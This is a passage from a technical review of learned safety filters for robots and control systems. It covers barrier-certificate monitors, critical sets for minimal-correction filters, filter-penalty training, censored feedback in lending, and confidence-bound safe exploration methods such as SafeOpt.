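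Tabbara and Sibai object to repeated retraining on more practical grounds, because collecting new trajectories is expensive and can be dangerous while the filter is only half trained. They instead train on a fixed dataset, with a penalty that lowers the safety scores of states reached by randomly chosen actions. The filter then steers the system away from states the dataset barely covers. In an image-based navigation task, this cut the collision rate from 14 per cent with an ordinary learned filter to 1.3 per cent, and raised the success rate from 60 to 79 per cent.

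Avoiding unfamiliar states is sensible when nobody can collect more data. But if engineers retrained this filter on its own trajectories, the familiar region could shrink with each round. The same could happen with the artificial unsafe points in the method of Robey and colleagues.

### An alarm for a barrier that no longer holds

A learned filter can also become wrong because the robot changes after training. *Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a monitor that checks for this during operation. A barrier certificate is a function $B$ that gives an upper limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe region. Lower values are better, the opposite of the barrier functions described so far, and $B$ is at least 1 outside the region. The certificate is valid only if, on average, $B$ does not rise from one step to the next.

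The monitor keeps a score that starts at 1 in each run and grows when $B$ rises:

$$M_t = \prod_{s=1}^{t}\big(1 + \lambda_{s-1}\,[B(x_s) - B(x_{s-1})]\big)$$

The weight $\lambda_{s-1}$ depends on earlier changes in $B$ during the same run. It is zero when the recent trend is downward, so falls in $B$ during that time do not reduce the score. The monitor raises an alarm when

$$M_t \ge \frac{a^{K-t}}{\alpha}$$

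where $K$ is the maximum length of the run. If $a$ is at least 1 and the certificate is valid, the probability of a false alarm during a run is at most $\alpha$. A smaller $a$ makes early alarms easier but weakens this guarantee.

Cao and colleagues tested the monitor on a simulated robot arm, whose controller turns camera images and written instructions into movements. The arm had three tasks: opening a drawer, putting a bowl on a plate and putting a wine bottle on a rack. In each, it had to stay inside a box-shaped workspace. They introduced six faults, such as rotating the arm's commands by 180 degrees or pushing its hand with a constant force. They ran each task ten times with each fault, for a total of 180 faulty runs.

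With an $\alpha$ of 0.1 and an $a$ slightly below 1, the alarm threshold rose from about 3.7 to 10 over 300 steps, and the limit on false alarms was 27 per cent. An alarm locked the arm in place. If every step multiplied the score by 1.1, the alarm would come after 15 steps, or three quarters of a second.

| Result in 180 faulty runs | No stop | Stop at alarm | After updating the controller |
|---|---|---|---|
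| Runs with an alarm | 137 | 137 | 33 |
| Runs in which the arm left the box | 83 | 19 | 1 |
| Completed tasks | 12 | 10 | 101 |

The monitor raised no alarms in 30 runs without faults. In the runs with faults, at least 54 alarms came when the arm would have stayed in the box anyway, because the monitor tests whether the certificate still holds, not whether the arm will leave the box. For some faults the alarm came too late, especially those that pushed the arm out within 35 to 39 steps.

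The monitor can detect a certificate that has become too optimistic before an accident happens, but it can't detect one that is too cautious. For example, a function equal to 1 everywhere meets every condition for a valid certificate and never causes an alarm, because it never rises. Yet it guarantees only that the probability of leaving the safe region is at most 100 per cent.

In a small simulated oscillator, a disturbance caused alarms in 47 per cent of runs, although the system never left its safe region. The researchers used the recorded runs to retrain the certificate, and the alarms stopped. In a second oscillator, they retrained both the certificate and the controller, which cut the share of unsafe runs from 43 per cent to 0.04 per cent.

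For the robot arm, they left the certificate unchanged and corrected the controller's commands. They collected three extra runs for each combination of task and fault, ending each run when the alarm sounded or the arm left the box. From these runs they estimated how the faulty arm responded to commands, then adjusted later commands to produce the intended movement. Completed tasks rose to 101 because the new commands accounted for the fault, but the update added no information about where danger begins.

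Stopping early also limited the data for this repair. When the researchers rotated the commands by 137 or 180 degrees in the bowl task, the alarm came after 23 to 38 steps. The three extra runs then supplied 94 recorded steps for one fault and 85 for the other, and only 1 of the 20 runs with the updated controller succeeded. With a constant alarm threshold of 10, the alarms came later, the extra runs supplied 141 and 115 steps, and 16 of the 20 runs with the updated controller succeeded. But across all 180 faulty runs, the later alarms let the arm leave the box 40 times instead of 19.

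## A hovering-craft model that needs only part of the boundary

A mistake in the boundary estimate does harm only if it changes what the system does. If a delivery van never goes faster than 10 m/s, it doesn't matter whether its filter sets the limit at 15 or 20 m/s. In *On exploration requirements for learning safety constraints*, Massiani, Heim and Trimpe (2021) prove more generally that a filter needs an accurate boundary only where the nominal policy pushes against it. They also argue that a system collects the data it needs there simply by following its nominal policy. If they are right, much of the data missing in the earlier cases would have been little use.

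### A craft that can sink too far

Their example is a simulated craft that hovers above the ground and can only move up or down. It first appeared in *A Learnable Safety Measure* (Heim, von Rohr and colleagues, 2019), where its position changes according to

$$\dot{s} = 0.1 + \tanh(0.75\,s) - a$$

Here $s$ is how far the craft has sunk, with the ground at $s = 2$, and $a$ is its thrust. The first two terms are the pull of gravity, which in this model gets stronger closer to the ground. The thrust can change only once a second.

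Massiani and colleagues allow thrusts from 0 to 0.8. Gravity reaches 0.8 at an $s$ of about 1.16, so a craft that sinks below that point will crash even at full thrust, though it is still in the air. The safe set is everything above that point.

Suppose the craft is halfway down, at $s = 1$. It needs a thrust of at least 0.61 to avoid sinking past 1.16 in the next second. The nominal policy in the main experiment, a fixed linear rule, proposes a thrust of 0.4 here. The filter replaces this with the closest thrust it allows. With an exact boundary, that would be 0.61, the best safe action in that it changes the proposal least.

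### The critical set

A constraint, in this work, is the set of all combinations of state and action that the filter allows. Massiani and colleagues ask which constraints make the filter choose the best safe action every time. The answer depends on what they call the critical set:

$$Q_{\text{crit}} = \{(s,a) \text{ unsafe} : s \text{ in the safe set},\ |a - \pi(s)| \le |a^{*}(s) - \pi(s)|\}$$

The nominal policy proposes $\pi(s)$, and the best safe action is $a^{*}(s)$. An action is critical if it leads to failure and is at least as close to the proposal as $a^{*}(s)$ is. At $s = 1$, the best safe thrust is 0.21 away from the proposal, so the critical thrusts run from 0.19 to 0.61.

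| Thrust at $s = 1$ | Result | What the constraint must do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.19 | Crash | Nothing, because 0.61 is closer to the proposal |
| 0.19 to just under 0.61 | Crash | Exclude it |
| 0.61 | Safe | Include it |
| Above 0.61 | Safe | Nothing, because 0.61 is closer to the proposal |

The theorem covers constraints that include the best safe action in every state of the safe set. Such a constraint makes the filter choose correctly in all of those states if and only if it excludes the whole critical set.

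The safe action closest to the proposal is available to the filter, so the filter never picks one further away. Any action at least as close is either safe or critical. If the constraint excludes the critical actions, the filter must therefore pick a safe action that is as close to the proposal as any safe action can be. Conversely, if the constraint allowed a critical action, the filter could pick it instead of the safe one.

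At $s = 1$, the constraint can therefore misclassify nearly half of the possible thrusts without affecting the craft. It can block every safe thrust above 0.61 and even allow fatal ones below 0.19. Massiani and colleagues conclude that engineers don't always need a conservative estimate of a safe set.

### Data from the edge

A filter that makes the smallest possible correction holds the system at the edge of what it allows. In the braking example, the car made half of its approaches at exactly 15 m/s, the filter's limit. If the filter had slowed the car to 5 m/s whenever it intervened, far fewer of the recorded speeds would have been near the limit. Massiani and colleagues call their approach greedy because the craft always takes the allowed action closest to the one the nominal policy proposes and never detours to gather data. If the constraint allows no action in some state, the craft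 follows the nominal policy.

Greedy exploration is good at finding critical actions that the constraint wrongly allows. The filter selects such an action over the best safe one, so the craft keeps trying it, or others like it, until the learner has excluded them.

Wrongly blocked actions are harder to recover. The theorem assumes that the constraint already includes the best safe actions, which is false when the filter is too cautious. In the braking example, the best response to a proposal of 18 m/s is 18 m/s, but the filter executes 15 m/s, and a log of crashes alone never corrected this error.

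The craft's learner learns more from each step because it uses the safety measure introduced by Heim and colleagues in 2019. The measure of a state is the amount of safe actions available in it. At $s = 0.5$ every thrust is safe, so the measure is 0.8. At $s = 1$ it is 0.19, and at 1.16 it is zero. The learner scores each action by the measure of the state it leads to, and fits these scores with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that gives a prediction and an uncertainty at every point. If the scores at the estimated edge are still well above zero, the model predicts that actions slightly beyond the edge are safe too, and the constraint expands. The car's learner could use the distance left after stopping in the same way. At 15 m/s, that distance is 11 metres.

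This works only if safety declines gradually. Heim and colleagues also tested a simple model of a running robot, starting from a very cautious estimate. The measure shrank smoothly along most of the boundary, which the learner found with few or no failures, but dropped abruptly along one side, which the learner needed many failures to locate.

The scores also depend partly on the estimate they are supposed to improve. After each step, the learner observes the new state but not how many safe actions it offers, so it looks that number up in its current estimate. Only a crash gives a score that doesn't depend on the estimate. If the estimate wrongly shows no safe actions in the new state, the learner gives the safe action that led there a score of zero, then treats that score as new evidence. The 2019 method reduces this risk by scoring with an optimistic version of the estimate and choosing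 actions with a cautious one, favouring the actions it is least certain about. Its proof that the estimate converges to the truth assumes an optimistic initial estimate and unlimited samples.

### 196 samples and four crashes

Massiani and colleagues tested greedy exploration with the same learner but a cautious start, so the convergence proof did not cover their experiment. Over 20 episodes of at most ten steps each, the craft collected 196 samples with the linear nominal policy and crashed four times, the last time in episode 15. By the end, the filtered thrust differed from the best safe thrust by at most 2 per cent of the full thrust range on average, and by at most 10 per cent at worst. The estimate still missed 43 per cent of all safe combinations of state and thrust.

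They then replaced the linear rule with a policy that proposes thrusts at random. Because this policy can propose any thrust, every unsafe action in the safe set's states is critical and every safe action matters. After 197 samples, the estimate missed only 9 per cent of the safe combinations. The random policy needed nearly the whole boundary and collected data all along it, while the linear policy collected data mostly on the part it needed.

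The first experiment shows that a filter doesn't need to know its whole boundary, and that a cautious estimate can grow under its own filter. But the researchers began every episode at a random position inside the current estimate. These 20 restarts spread the samples over positions that a craft in continuous use might seldom reach. A deployed system normally starts each run where the last one ended, or in the same parking space.

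The four crashes matter more. A critical action leads to failure by definition, so the craft is lost whenever greedy exploration tests one. The learner may exclude some critical actions in advance because scores nearby are already close to zero, but this isn't guaranteed. In the 2019 experiments, which deliberately gave the craft's learner a poor start, the failure rate was 8 per cent over 250 samples. Four crashes in 196 decisions would end a passenger-car project. Heim and colleagues recommend their method for systems whose failures are "costly but not critical", such as small walking robots and robots with soft parts.

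### When the nominal policy changes

The nominal policy's proposals define the critical set, so the set changes when the proposals do. Suppose the learned constraint at $s = 1$ allows thrusts of 0.15 or less, which are fatal, as well as thrusts of 0.61 or more. If the policy proposes 0.4, the filter picks the closest allowed thrust, 0.61, and the craft survives. If engineers then update the policy to save fuel and it proposes 0.3, the closest allowed thrust is 0.15. The craft crashes, even though the filter is unchanged and would have passed every test with the old policy.

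Massiani and colleagues acknowledge that the critical set changes with the policy, but they do not settle how much new data a changing policy would require. A cautious constraint avoids this kind of crash, but it can needlessly block the new policy in regions the old one never visited.

The filter itself can also change the nominal policy. Engineers often train a policy with the filter switched on and penalize it for each correction. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, explain why a penalty helps. A filter that picks the closest safe action turns many proposed actions into the same executed one. For the craft at $s = 1$, proposals of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5 all become 0.61 and earn the same reward, so the policy can't learn from the reward that 0.5 was the closest to safe. A penalty proportional to the size of the correction provides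 that information because it is smallest for 0.5.

The strength of the penalty determines how much the policy relies on the filter. In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) trained a simulated drone to fly a figure-eight slightly larger than its allowed space. They then scored how well it followed the path with the filter on and with it off. A perfect score was 250.

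| Penalty weight | Score with filter | Score without filter |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
| 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

With a weak penalty, the drone relied on the filter so heavily that it could hardly fly the path without it. With a penalty weight of 10, it did equally well with and without the filter, although it still broke some limits without it. A stronger penalty also made the flight less jerky, which gives engineers a good reason to train a policy to avoid triggering its filter.

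Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *CBF-RL*, use such a penalty so they can remove the filter after training. In a simulated navigation task, a policy trained with both filter and penalty reached its goal without the filter in 92.7 per cent of runs, compared with 38.7 per cent for a policy trained with the filter alone. They also trained a humanoid robot this way, and it avoided obstacles and climbed stairs with no filter running. *HULK* (2026) applies the same approach to humanoids that push and carry things, and notes that the filter's theoretical guarantee does not cover the unfiltered policy.

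Leaving the system at the boundary can also keep it from completing its task. In a simulation in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters* (2026), an untrained controller pushed outward while the filter pushed back, and some runs came to rest on the boundary and never reached their target. After training, every run reached it. This improved task performance, but a system stuck on the boundary would have kept producing data there.

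A policy that has learned to avoid corrections weakens the case for greedy exploration. A safe proposal is its own best safe action, and no unsafe action can be as close to it, so the critical set is empty. Any constraint that contains the policy's proposals then satisfies the theorem's condition. For example, a 15 m/s limit satisfies it for a car that never proposes a higher speed, even if the car learned to stay within that limit only because the filter penalized it for going faster.

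Such a policy also keeps engineers from expanding a cautious estimate step by step. Suppose they notice the 11 metres to spare and raise the limit to 16. The original nominal policy still proposes speeds of up to 30, so the car will soon approach at 16 and provide evidence about whether 17 is safe. The trained policy keeps proposing 15 or less unless something makes it explore, so nobody learns how much room is left at 16.

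### Optimal behaviour under a perfect filter

Hsu and colleagues pointed out that a perfect filter need not reduce performance, and *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves this for reinforcement learning. The paper's perfect filter changes an action if and only if the action could take the system out of the largest possible safe set. Training with this filter never causes a failure. A learning algorithm that would converge without the filter also converges with it, provided it still explores enough, and the best policy it can find gets as much reward as the best safe policy.

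The main step in the proof compares the agent's choices with and without the filter:

$$\sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}} F\big(s, \phi(s,a)\big) = \sup_{a \in \mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)} F(s,a)$$

Here $F(s,a)$ is the immediate reward plus the discounted value of what follows, $\phi(s,a)$ is the action the filter executes, $\mathcal{A}_{\text{safe}}(s)$ is the set of all safe actions, and $\sup$ is the highest value the agent can reach. A perfect filter leaves every safe action unchanged and replaces every unsafe one with a safe one, so the agent can reach exactly the safe actions and loses no value by choosing through the filter.

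If a filter also blocks some safe actions, the set on the right shrinks to the actions the filter allows, and the agent learns the best behaviour within that smaller set. A car rewarded for speed would settle at the filter's limit of 15 m/s, and its training would converge without any sign that 20 m/s was safe. The theorem excludes this case because it assumes that a perfect filter exists, that the filter and the system's dynamics stay fixed, and that every episode starts in the safe set.

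Oh and colleagues' theorem requires the filter to be right about every action, but the same filter then works for any number of tasks. Massiani and colleagues' theorem allows large errors, but only for one nominal policy at a time. *Turning Safety into Competence* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) extends Oh and colleagues' stronger result to games between two robots, again with perfect filters. None of these proofs explains how to detect that a filter is too cautious.

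Oh and colleagues could not compute a perfect filter for their own experiments, which had at least 40 observed variables, so they trained approximate ones. Their simulated car had to drive fast around a circle without touching the walls. One filter relied on a learned safety score. The other simulated each proposed action, followed by up to 100 steps of a fallback policy, and allowed the action if the car could still come to a stop. The second filter had no violations in five training runs, and its car earned significantly more reward than the car with the first. Because the second filter tested actions in simulation, it did not depend on a record of what had happened when the car took similar actions before.

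## Lenders that approve some applicants below the cut-off

A bank learns whether an applicant would repay a loan only if it grants the loan. Researchers who study lending call this censored feedback, and a safety filter gets the same one-sided feedback. But a default only costs money, so a bank can approve some real applicants it expects to default and see whether they repay, much as Massiani and colleagues could let their simulated craft crash.

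### Apple tasting and the hot stove

Helmbold, Littlestone and Long (1992), in *Apple tasting and nearly one-sided learning*, modelled this problem mathematically. A learner sees apples one at a time and either tastes or discards each one. Tasting a rotten apple is a mistake, and so is discarding a good one, but only tasting reveals whether the apple was good. Harris (2023), in *Strategic Apple Tasting*, gives lending and hiring as examples of this problem.

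Suppose a learner that always finds out the answer would accept at most $M_+$ bad apples and reject at most $M_-$ good ones. Raman, Subedi and colleagues (2023), in *Apple Tasting*, restate the original result that such a learner can be converted into one that learns only by tasting. Over $T$ apples, the average number of mistakes is then at most

$$M_+ + 2\sqrt{T M_-}$$

If $M_+$ is 5 and $M_-$ is 4, the fully informed learner makes at most 9 mistakes, however many apples it sees. The limit for the tasting learner is 405 mistakes in 10,000 apples and 4,005 in a million. The mistakes never stop, but the limit falls from about 4 per cent of the apples to about 0.4 per cent.

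How much the missing feedback matters depends on which kind of apple is rare. If exactly one variety is rotten, the learner can taste apples until it finds that variety, making only one mistake. If exactly one variety is good, tasting everything can lead to many mistakes, and discarding everything teaches the learner nothing. *Deterministic Apple Tasting* (Chase and Mehalel, 2024) describes a rule for such cases that needs no randomness. With 10,000 apples, the learner discards each variety the first 100 times it appears and tastes it the next time. It then wrongly discards at most 100 good apples, and it tastes fewer than 100 rotten ones because fewer than 100 varieties can appear that often. Under this rule, repeated rejection is a reason to test, whereas an engineer who refits a filter on its own blocks treats each rejection as more evidence of danger.

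In *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, Denrell and March (2001) found a related bias in how people and organisations learn, called the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's cat, which burns itself once on a hot stove and then avoids cold stoves too (Fujikawa, *On the relative importance of the hot stove effect*). Learners who overestimate an option keep choosing it and discover the error, but those who underestimate an option stop choosing it, so the error remains.

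For example, suppose an investment gains or loses 1 with equal probability, so its true average is 0. An investor who loses the first time stops investing and estimates the average at −1. One who gains invests once more and averages the two results, which gives 1 or 0. Across many such investors, the average estimate is −0.25.

Denrell proves in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* that trying a disappointing option less often, instead of giving it up, reduces the bias but doesn't remove it. If the investors try once more after a loss and three more times after a gain, their average estimate is still −0.125. Denrell and March note that slower or less precise learning also weakens the effect, but it means staying longer with options that really are bad.

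### How approved applicants distort the estimates

*Adaptive Data Debiasing through Bounded Exploration* (Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh, 2021) studies a lender that scores each applicant. The lender estimates the distribution of scores among people who would repay and among people who would default. It then sets the cut-off that should lead to the fewest wrong decisions.

They prove that a lender who learns only from applicants above the cut-off will overestimate both distributions. One of their simulations uses bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, centred on 10 for repayers and 7 for defaulters. If the two groups are the same size, the best cut-off is 8.5. But the defaulters who score above 8.5 average 8.9, and the repayers above it average 10.1. A lender who mistakes these for the averages of the whole groups will raise the cut-off to 9.5. If it refits using only the applicants approved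 since then, the cut-off rises to 10.2.

| Refits | Cut-off | Repayers rejected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.5 | 7% |
| One | 9.5 | 32% |
| Two | 10.2 | 58% |

The lender started with the best possible cut-off and gradually became more cautious. A lender who knew the exact shape of both curves could work out the missing part from the visible part. But its beliefs about rejected applicants would then depend on the assumed shape, and it would have no loans to check them against.

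### Exploring down to a limit

Approving rejected applicants at random would supply the missing data, but it would include some with very low scores who will almost certainly default. Yang and colleagues therefore set a second, lower limit and approve no one who scores below it. Their algorithm repeats the following steps with each batch of applicants.

The lender first calculates the cut-off $\theta$ from its current estimates. It then sets the lower limit, $\text{LB}$, so that

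$$\hat{F}_0(\text{LB}) = 2\hat{F}_0(\hat{\omega}_0) - \hat{F}_0(\theta)$$

Here $\hat{F}_0(x)$ is the estimated share of defaulters who score below $x$, and $\hat{\omega}_0$ is a reference point in that distribution, such as its median. Under the formula, the lender expects as many defaulters between the limit and the reference point as between the reference point and the cut-off.

Suppose the lender believes the two curves are centred on 8 and 11, each one point too high. It sets the cut-off at 9.5 and, using the median as its reference point, sets the lower limit at 6.5. It approves everyone above 9.5, rejects everyone below 6.5, and approves those in between with probability $\epsilon$.

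The lender then updates its estimates. It expected half of the defaulters between 6.5 and 9.5 to score below 8, but about 78 per cent do. It moves its reference point to the median of the defaulters observed in this range, which is about 7.4 in a large batch. The reference point stops moving when it reaches 7, where equal numbers of defaulters fall on either side. The lender corrects the repayers' curve in a similar way, using records from both sides of the cut-off. It keeps each record from above the cut-off only with probability $\epsilon$, because otherwise high scores would again be over-represented.

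The probability $\epsilon$ starts at 1 and falls over time, either on a fixed schedule or as the observed errors get closer to the expected ones. The lender can also limit how far below the cut-off it explores by choosing a higher reference point. The table shows the effect for the lender whose cut-off is 9.5.

| Reference point | Lower limit | Wrongly rejected repayers within reach | Defaults per 100 exploratory loans |
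|---|---|---|---|
| No lower limit | None | 100% | 76 |
| 50th percentile | 6.5 | 99.9% | 69 |
| 60th percentile | 7.4 | 99% | 53 |
| 70th percentile | 7.9 | 94% | 37 |

In this example, exploring only a fairly short way below the cut-off reaches nearly all the people the lender should have approved, with half as many defaults per loan as exploring with no lower limit. Exploration becomes less rewarding as the cut-off improves. At the correct cut-off of 8.5, with the 60th percentile as the reference point, about 91 of every 100 exploratory loans would end in default.

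### When the estimates converge

Yang and colleagues prove that each update moves the estimates in the right direction on average, and that the estimates eventually reach the true values. The theorem assumes that each distribution has a single peak, that the cut-off always lies between the two reference points, and that the lender always keeps exploring to some extent.

The most demanding assumption is that the lender knows the shape of each distribution and is wrong about only one number, its position. Loans just below the cut-off can then correct the whole curve, including the part below the lower limit, which the lender never tests. But if a second group of reliable borrowers has very low scores because they recently arrived in the country and have no credit history, the distribution of repayers has a second peak at low scores, and the lender may never approve anyone from that group.

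Yang and colleagues also tried the method when both the centre and the spread of each curve were unknown. It corrected both in simulation, although the error in the spread grew at first.

They then tested the algorithm on existing records, which include the outcomes of people the algorithm would reject. The Adult dataset covers 48,842 people from a 1994 US census database, and the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. The FICO dataset contains 174,048 credit scores. They made the first estimates from 2.5 per cent of the Adult data and 0.3 per cent of the FICO data, then fed in the rest as a stream of applicants.

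In the FICO data, the initial estimate put the average score of non-white repayers at 0.55 on a scale from 0 to 1, when the true figure was 0.51. The algorithm corrected the estimates for repayers and defaulters among both white and non-white applicants. In the Adult data, it did not fully correct the estimate for non-white high earners, because there were only 1,080 of them. It succeeded after the researchers added 60,000 synthetic records. Exploration was frequent throughout this test because $\epsilon$ fell by 0.1 after every 10,000 people and was still 0.6 when the original data ran out.

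On simulated data, deeper exploration led to fewer wrong decisions overall, because the lender learned faster. But when the researchers gave mistakes more weight the further the applicant's score was from the cut-off, shallower exploration did better. The best depth therefore depends on how much worse a mistake far from the cut-off is than one near it.

### Starting with a smaller loan

In *Adaptive bounded exploration and intermediate actions for data debiasing*, Yang, Liu and Naghizadeh (2025) add a cheaper test, which they call an intermediate action. The lender can offer an applicant below the cut-off a very small loan instead of a full one. An employer could similarly offer an internship.

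The result of a small loan is less reliable than that of a full loan. In Yang and colleagues' model, everyone who would repay a full loan also repays a small one, but so does a fraction $\gamma$ of those who would default on a full loan. Suppose the lender makes 100 small loans, 60 of them to people who would default on a full loan, and $\gamma$ is 0.5, the value in the experiments. Thirty borrowers default and 70 repay, but 30 of those 70 would have defaulted on a full loan. The update in their proof excludes repaid small loans below the cut-off, so those loans do not directly show that the lender was too strict.

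They compare the two kinds of loan over two periods, with exploration only in the first. If both distributions are bell curves with the same spread, full loans bring the second cut-off at least as close to the best one, on average. Small loans still cost less overall when

$$\left(1 - \frac{N_2}{N_1}\right)\left(L_2^h \alpha_0 - L_1^h \alpha_1\right) \ge L_2^l (1-\gamma)\,\alpha_0$$

Here $N_1$ and $N_2$ are the numbers of applicants in the first and second periods, and $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are the shares who would default and repay. The lender loses $L_2^h$ on a full default, $L_2^l$ on a small one, and $L_1^h$ when it rejects a good applicant. Suppose these losses are 10, 1 and 2, $\alpha_0$ and $\alpha_1$ are equal, and $\gamma$ is 0.5. The condition then holds only if the second period has at most 94 per cent as many applicants as the first. A lender that expects to use its new cut-off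 for years cannot rely on the condition, because the benefit of a more accurate cut-off grows with every later applicant.

The condition is also easier to meet when $\gamma$ is high. If $\gamma$ were 1, everyone would repay the small loan, so the lender would lose no money on the test but learn nothing from it. In experiments with 500 applicants per period from the Adult and FICO data, small loans cost less but corrected the estimates more slowly.

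### From loans to machines

Engineers can test physical safety filters as the lender does, just beyond the estimated boundary, where blocked actions are usually the least dangerous to try. Limiting how far past the boundary they test rules out tests whose failure is both likely and severe. They can also balance their records in the same way as the lender, so that thousands of routine successes don't outweigh a few exploratory ones.

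But the lending algorithm only works if some borrowers default, because it corrects the defaulters' curve by counting defaults. Even the shallowest search in the table produces 37 defaults per 100 exploratory loans. A bank can cover these losses with interest from other customers and keep lending, whereas a car that crashes in its first test may injure someone and can't be used in the second.

The depth limit also protects a machine less than it protects a bank. The lender calculates its limit from the estimate it is trying to correct, so an error in the estimate shifts the limit too. An applicant who scores one point lower is only somewhat more likely to default, but a small step past a machine's true boundary can turn certain success into certain failure, as with the running robot whose safety dropped abruptly along one side. With a sharp boundary, though, engineers may need far fewer tests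 than a lender who has to estimate probabilities, because a machine tends to behave the same way each time under identical conditions.

Lower-stakes tests are probably the most useful idea to carry over, and engineers can sometimes learn more from them than banks can. Repaying a small loan is weak evidence that someone could repay a large one. But if a car stops from 10 m/s in 6.25 metres, engineers can calculate how hard it brakes and predict its stopping distance at 20 m/s. The prediction fails if the brakes overheat at higher speeds. Engineers can also keep the test at full scale and make failure less harmful, for example by replacing a wall with foam or supporting a walking robot with a harness. The outcome then shows directly whether the action would be safe without the foam or harness, provided neither changes how the machine moves before it fails.

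## Expanding a safe region with confidence bounds

Engineers can sometimes correct a safety filter without any failures, whereas the lender could correct its cut-off only by making loans that ended in default. To do this, they need each safe test to measure how close the system came to failing. They start in a small region they know to be safe, called the safe seed, and use measurements from it to show that slightly bolder actions are safe before trying them.

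### Braking tests that measure the room left

In the braking example, a log of crashes and safe stops left the limit frozen at 15 m/s, although the true limit is 20. Suppose the car now also records how far from the barrier it stops. At an approach speed of $v$, this spare distance in metres is

$$m(v) = 25 - 0.0625\,v^2$$

The engineers don't know this formula. They know only that, at speeds up to 25 m/s, each extra m/s reduces the spare distance by at most 3.125 metres.

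A stop from 15 m/s leaves 10.94 metres to spare. If each extra m/s uses up at most 3.125 metres, the car can go 3.5 m/s faster and still stop in time. The engineers can therefore certify 18.5 m/s before anyone has tried it, then test at that speed and repeat the calculation.

| Speed tested (m/s) | Spare distance (m) | Safe increase (m/s) | New certified speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15.00 | 10.94 | 3.50 | 18.50 |
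| 18.50 | 3.61 | 1.16 | 19.66 |
| 19.66 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 19.93 |

After three tests the limit is within 0.1 m/s of the true value, and the car has not crashed. More tests would bring the limit closer to 20 m/s but never past it.

The engineers could not take these steps with only pass-or-fail outcomes. Without measured distances, they would have to assume that a stop from 15 m/s left no room to spare, so they could not increase the speed at all. They also could not apply the rule to the outcome itself, scored as 1 for a stop and 0 for a crash. That score jumps from 1 to 0 at 20 m/s, so no limit on its slope can be correct.

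### SafeOpt

Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015), in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, turned this idea into an algorithm called SafeOpt. One of their examples is the choice of electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a bad setting can be painful. The algorithm looks for the setting $x$ with the highest value $f(x)$, but it may never try one whose value is below a threshold $h$. With exact measurements, a tested setting $x'$ would show that $x$ is safe if

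$$f(x') - L\,d(x', x) \ge h$$

Here $d(x', x)$ is the distance between the two settings, and $L$, the Lipschitz constant, is the most that $f$ can change per unit of distance. The braking calculation uses the same rule with a threshold of zero.

Real measurements are noisy, so SafeOpt fits a Gaussian process and uses the lower end of its confidence interval in place of $f(x')$. It also uses the upper end when choosing what to test. A safe setting is a candidate if it might be the best one, or if a value at the upper end of its interval would make new settings safe. Settings that meet the second condition are called expanders. SafeOpt tests the most uncertain candidate, updates the intervals and repeats.

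To see whether expanders mattered, the researchers compared SafeOpt with a simpler rule that always tried the safe setting with the highest possible value. On 100 random functions, with 100 starting points each, the simpler rule found worse settings on average. Because it looked only for high values, it sometimes neglected the edge of the safe set, where values in this problem are lowest. The set then stopped growing and the search got stuck.

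They also ran both methods on existing records of film ratings and of rats' muscle responses to stimulation. Each method explored a large share of the settings it could safely reach and very rarely chose an unsafe one, while an ordinary optimiser soon broke the safety limit.

*Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) uses SafeOpt to tune a drone's controller. The safe seed is a set of controller parameters with which the drone already flies safely. *Stagewise Safe Bayesian Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2018) extends the approach to a broader class of safety functions.

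### A rover on unknown ground

SafeOpt can jump to any setting it has certified, but a rover has to drive to each new place, so it can use safe ground only if it can enter and leave safely. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (Murali, Deka and Baumann, 2026) presents an algorithm for this case, CoLSafe-MDP. The rover moves between the cells of a grid, and where each move leads is known, but the reward and safety value of each cell are not. A cell is safe if its safety value is at least $h$.

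The rover estimates a cell's safety value by averaging the noisy measurements it has made within a radius $\lambda$. If all $N$ of these measurements have equal weight, the true value lies within $\beta$ of the average, where

$$\beta = L\lambda + \frac{\sigma\sqrt{1+N}}{N}\sqrt{2\ln\!\left(\frac{2|S|}{\delta}\sqrt{1+N}\right)}$$

Here $\sigma$ describes the noise, $|S|$ is the number of cells, and $\delta$ is the permitted probability that any interval is ever wrong. In the first experiment, the grid had 400 cells, $L$ was 0.08 per cell, $\lambda$ was 1, $\sigma$ was 0.04 and $\delta$ was 0.05. With these numbers, $\beta$ is 0.33 after one measurement, 0.14 after ten and 0.10 after a hundred. It never falls below 0.08, because the average includes neighbouring cells, whose values can differ by that much.

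Suppose the threshold is zero and a cell's average after ten measurements is 0.5. Its true value is then at least 0.36. A cell four steps away in a straight line can be at most 0.32 lower, so it must be safe too. If the rover can reach that cell and return without leaving certified ground, the cell joins the pessimistic safe set, which contains every cell the rover may enter. This set grows by at most one move per update, so adding a cell four steps away takes four updates.

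The algorithm also keeps an optimistic safe set of cells that might still turn out to be safe, calculated from the upper ends of the intervals. A certified cell is an expander if one move from it leads to a cell in the optimistic set but not the pessimistic one. The algorithm picks the expander with the widest interval and sends the rover there by the shortest certified path. The rover takes measurements, the algorithm updates the averages and both sets, and the cycle repeats. If there are no expanders, the rover goes to the most uncertain certified cell.

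Exploration ends when every interval in the pessimistic set is narrow enough. The rover then collects reward without leaving that set. Unlike the filters in the earlier cases, this algorithm sends the rover to places where new data could change the boundary estimate.

Murali and colleagues compared their algorithm, CoLSafe-MDP, with SNO-MDP, an earlier method based on Gaussian processes. The computation for a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so twice as much data takes about eight times as long. CoLSafe-MDP only updates a few running totals after each measurement. On a 20 × 20 grid with random values, neither method entered an unsafe cell, and both found similar rewards. CoLSafe-MDP needed more steps because it is more cautious, but it took less computing time to certify safe cells.

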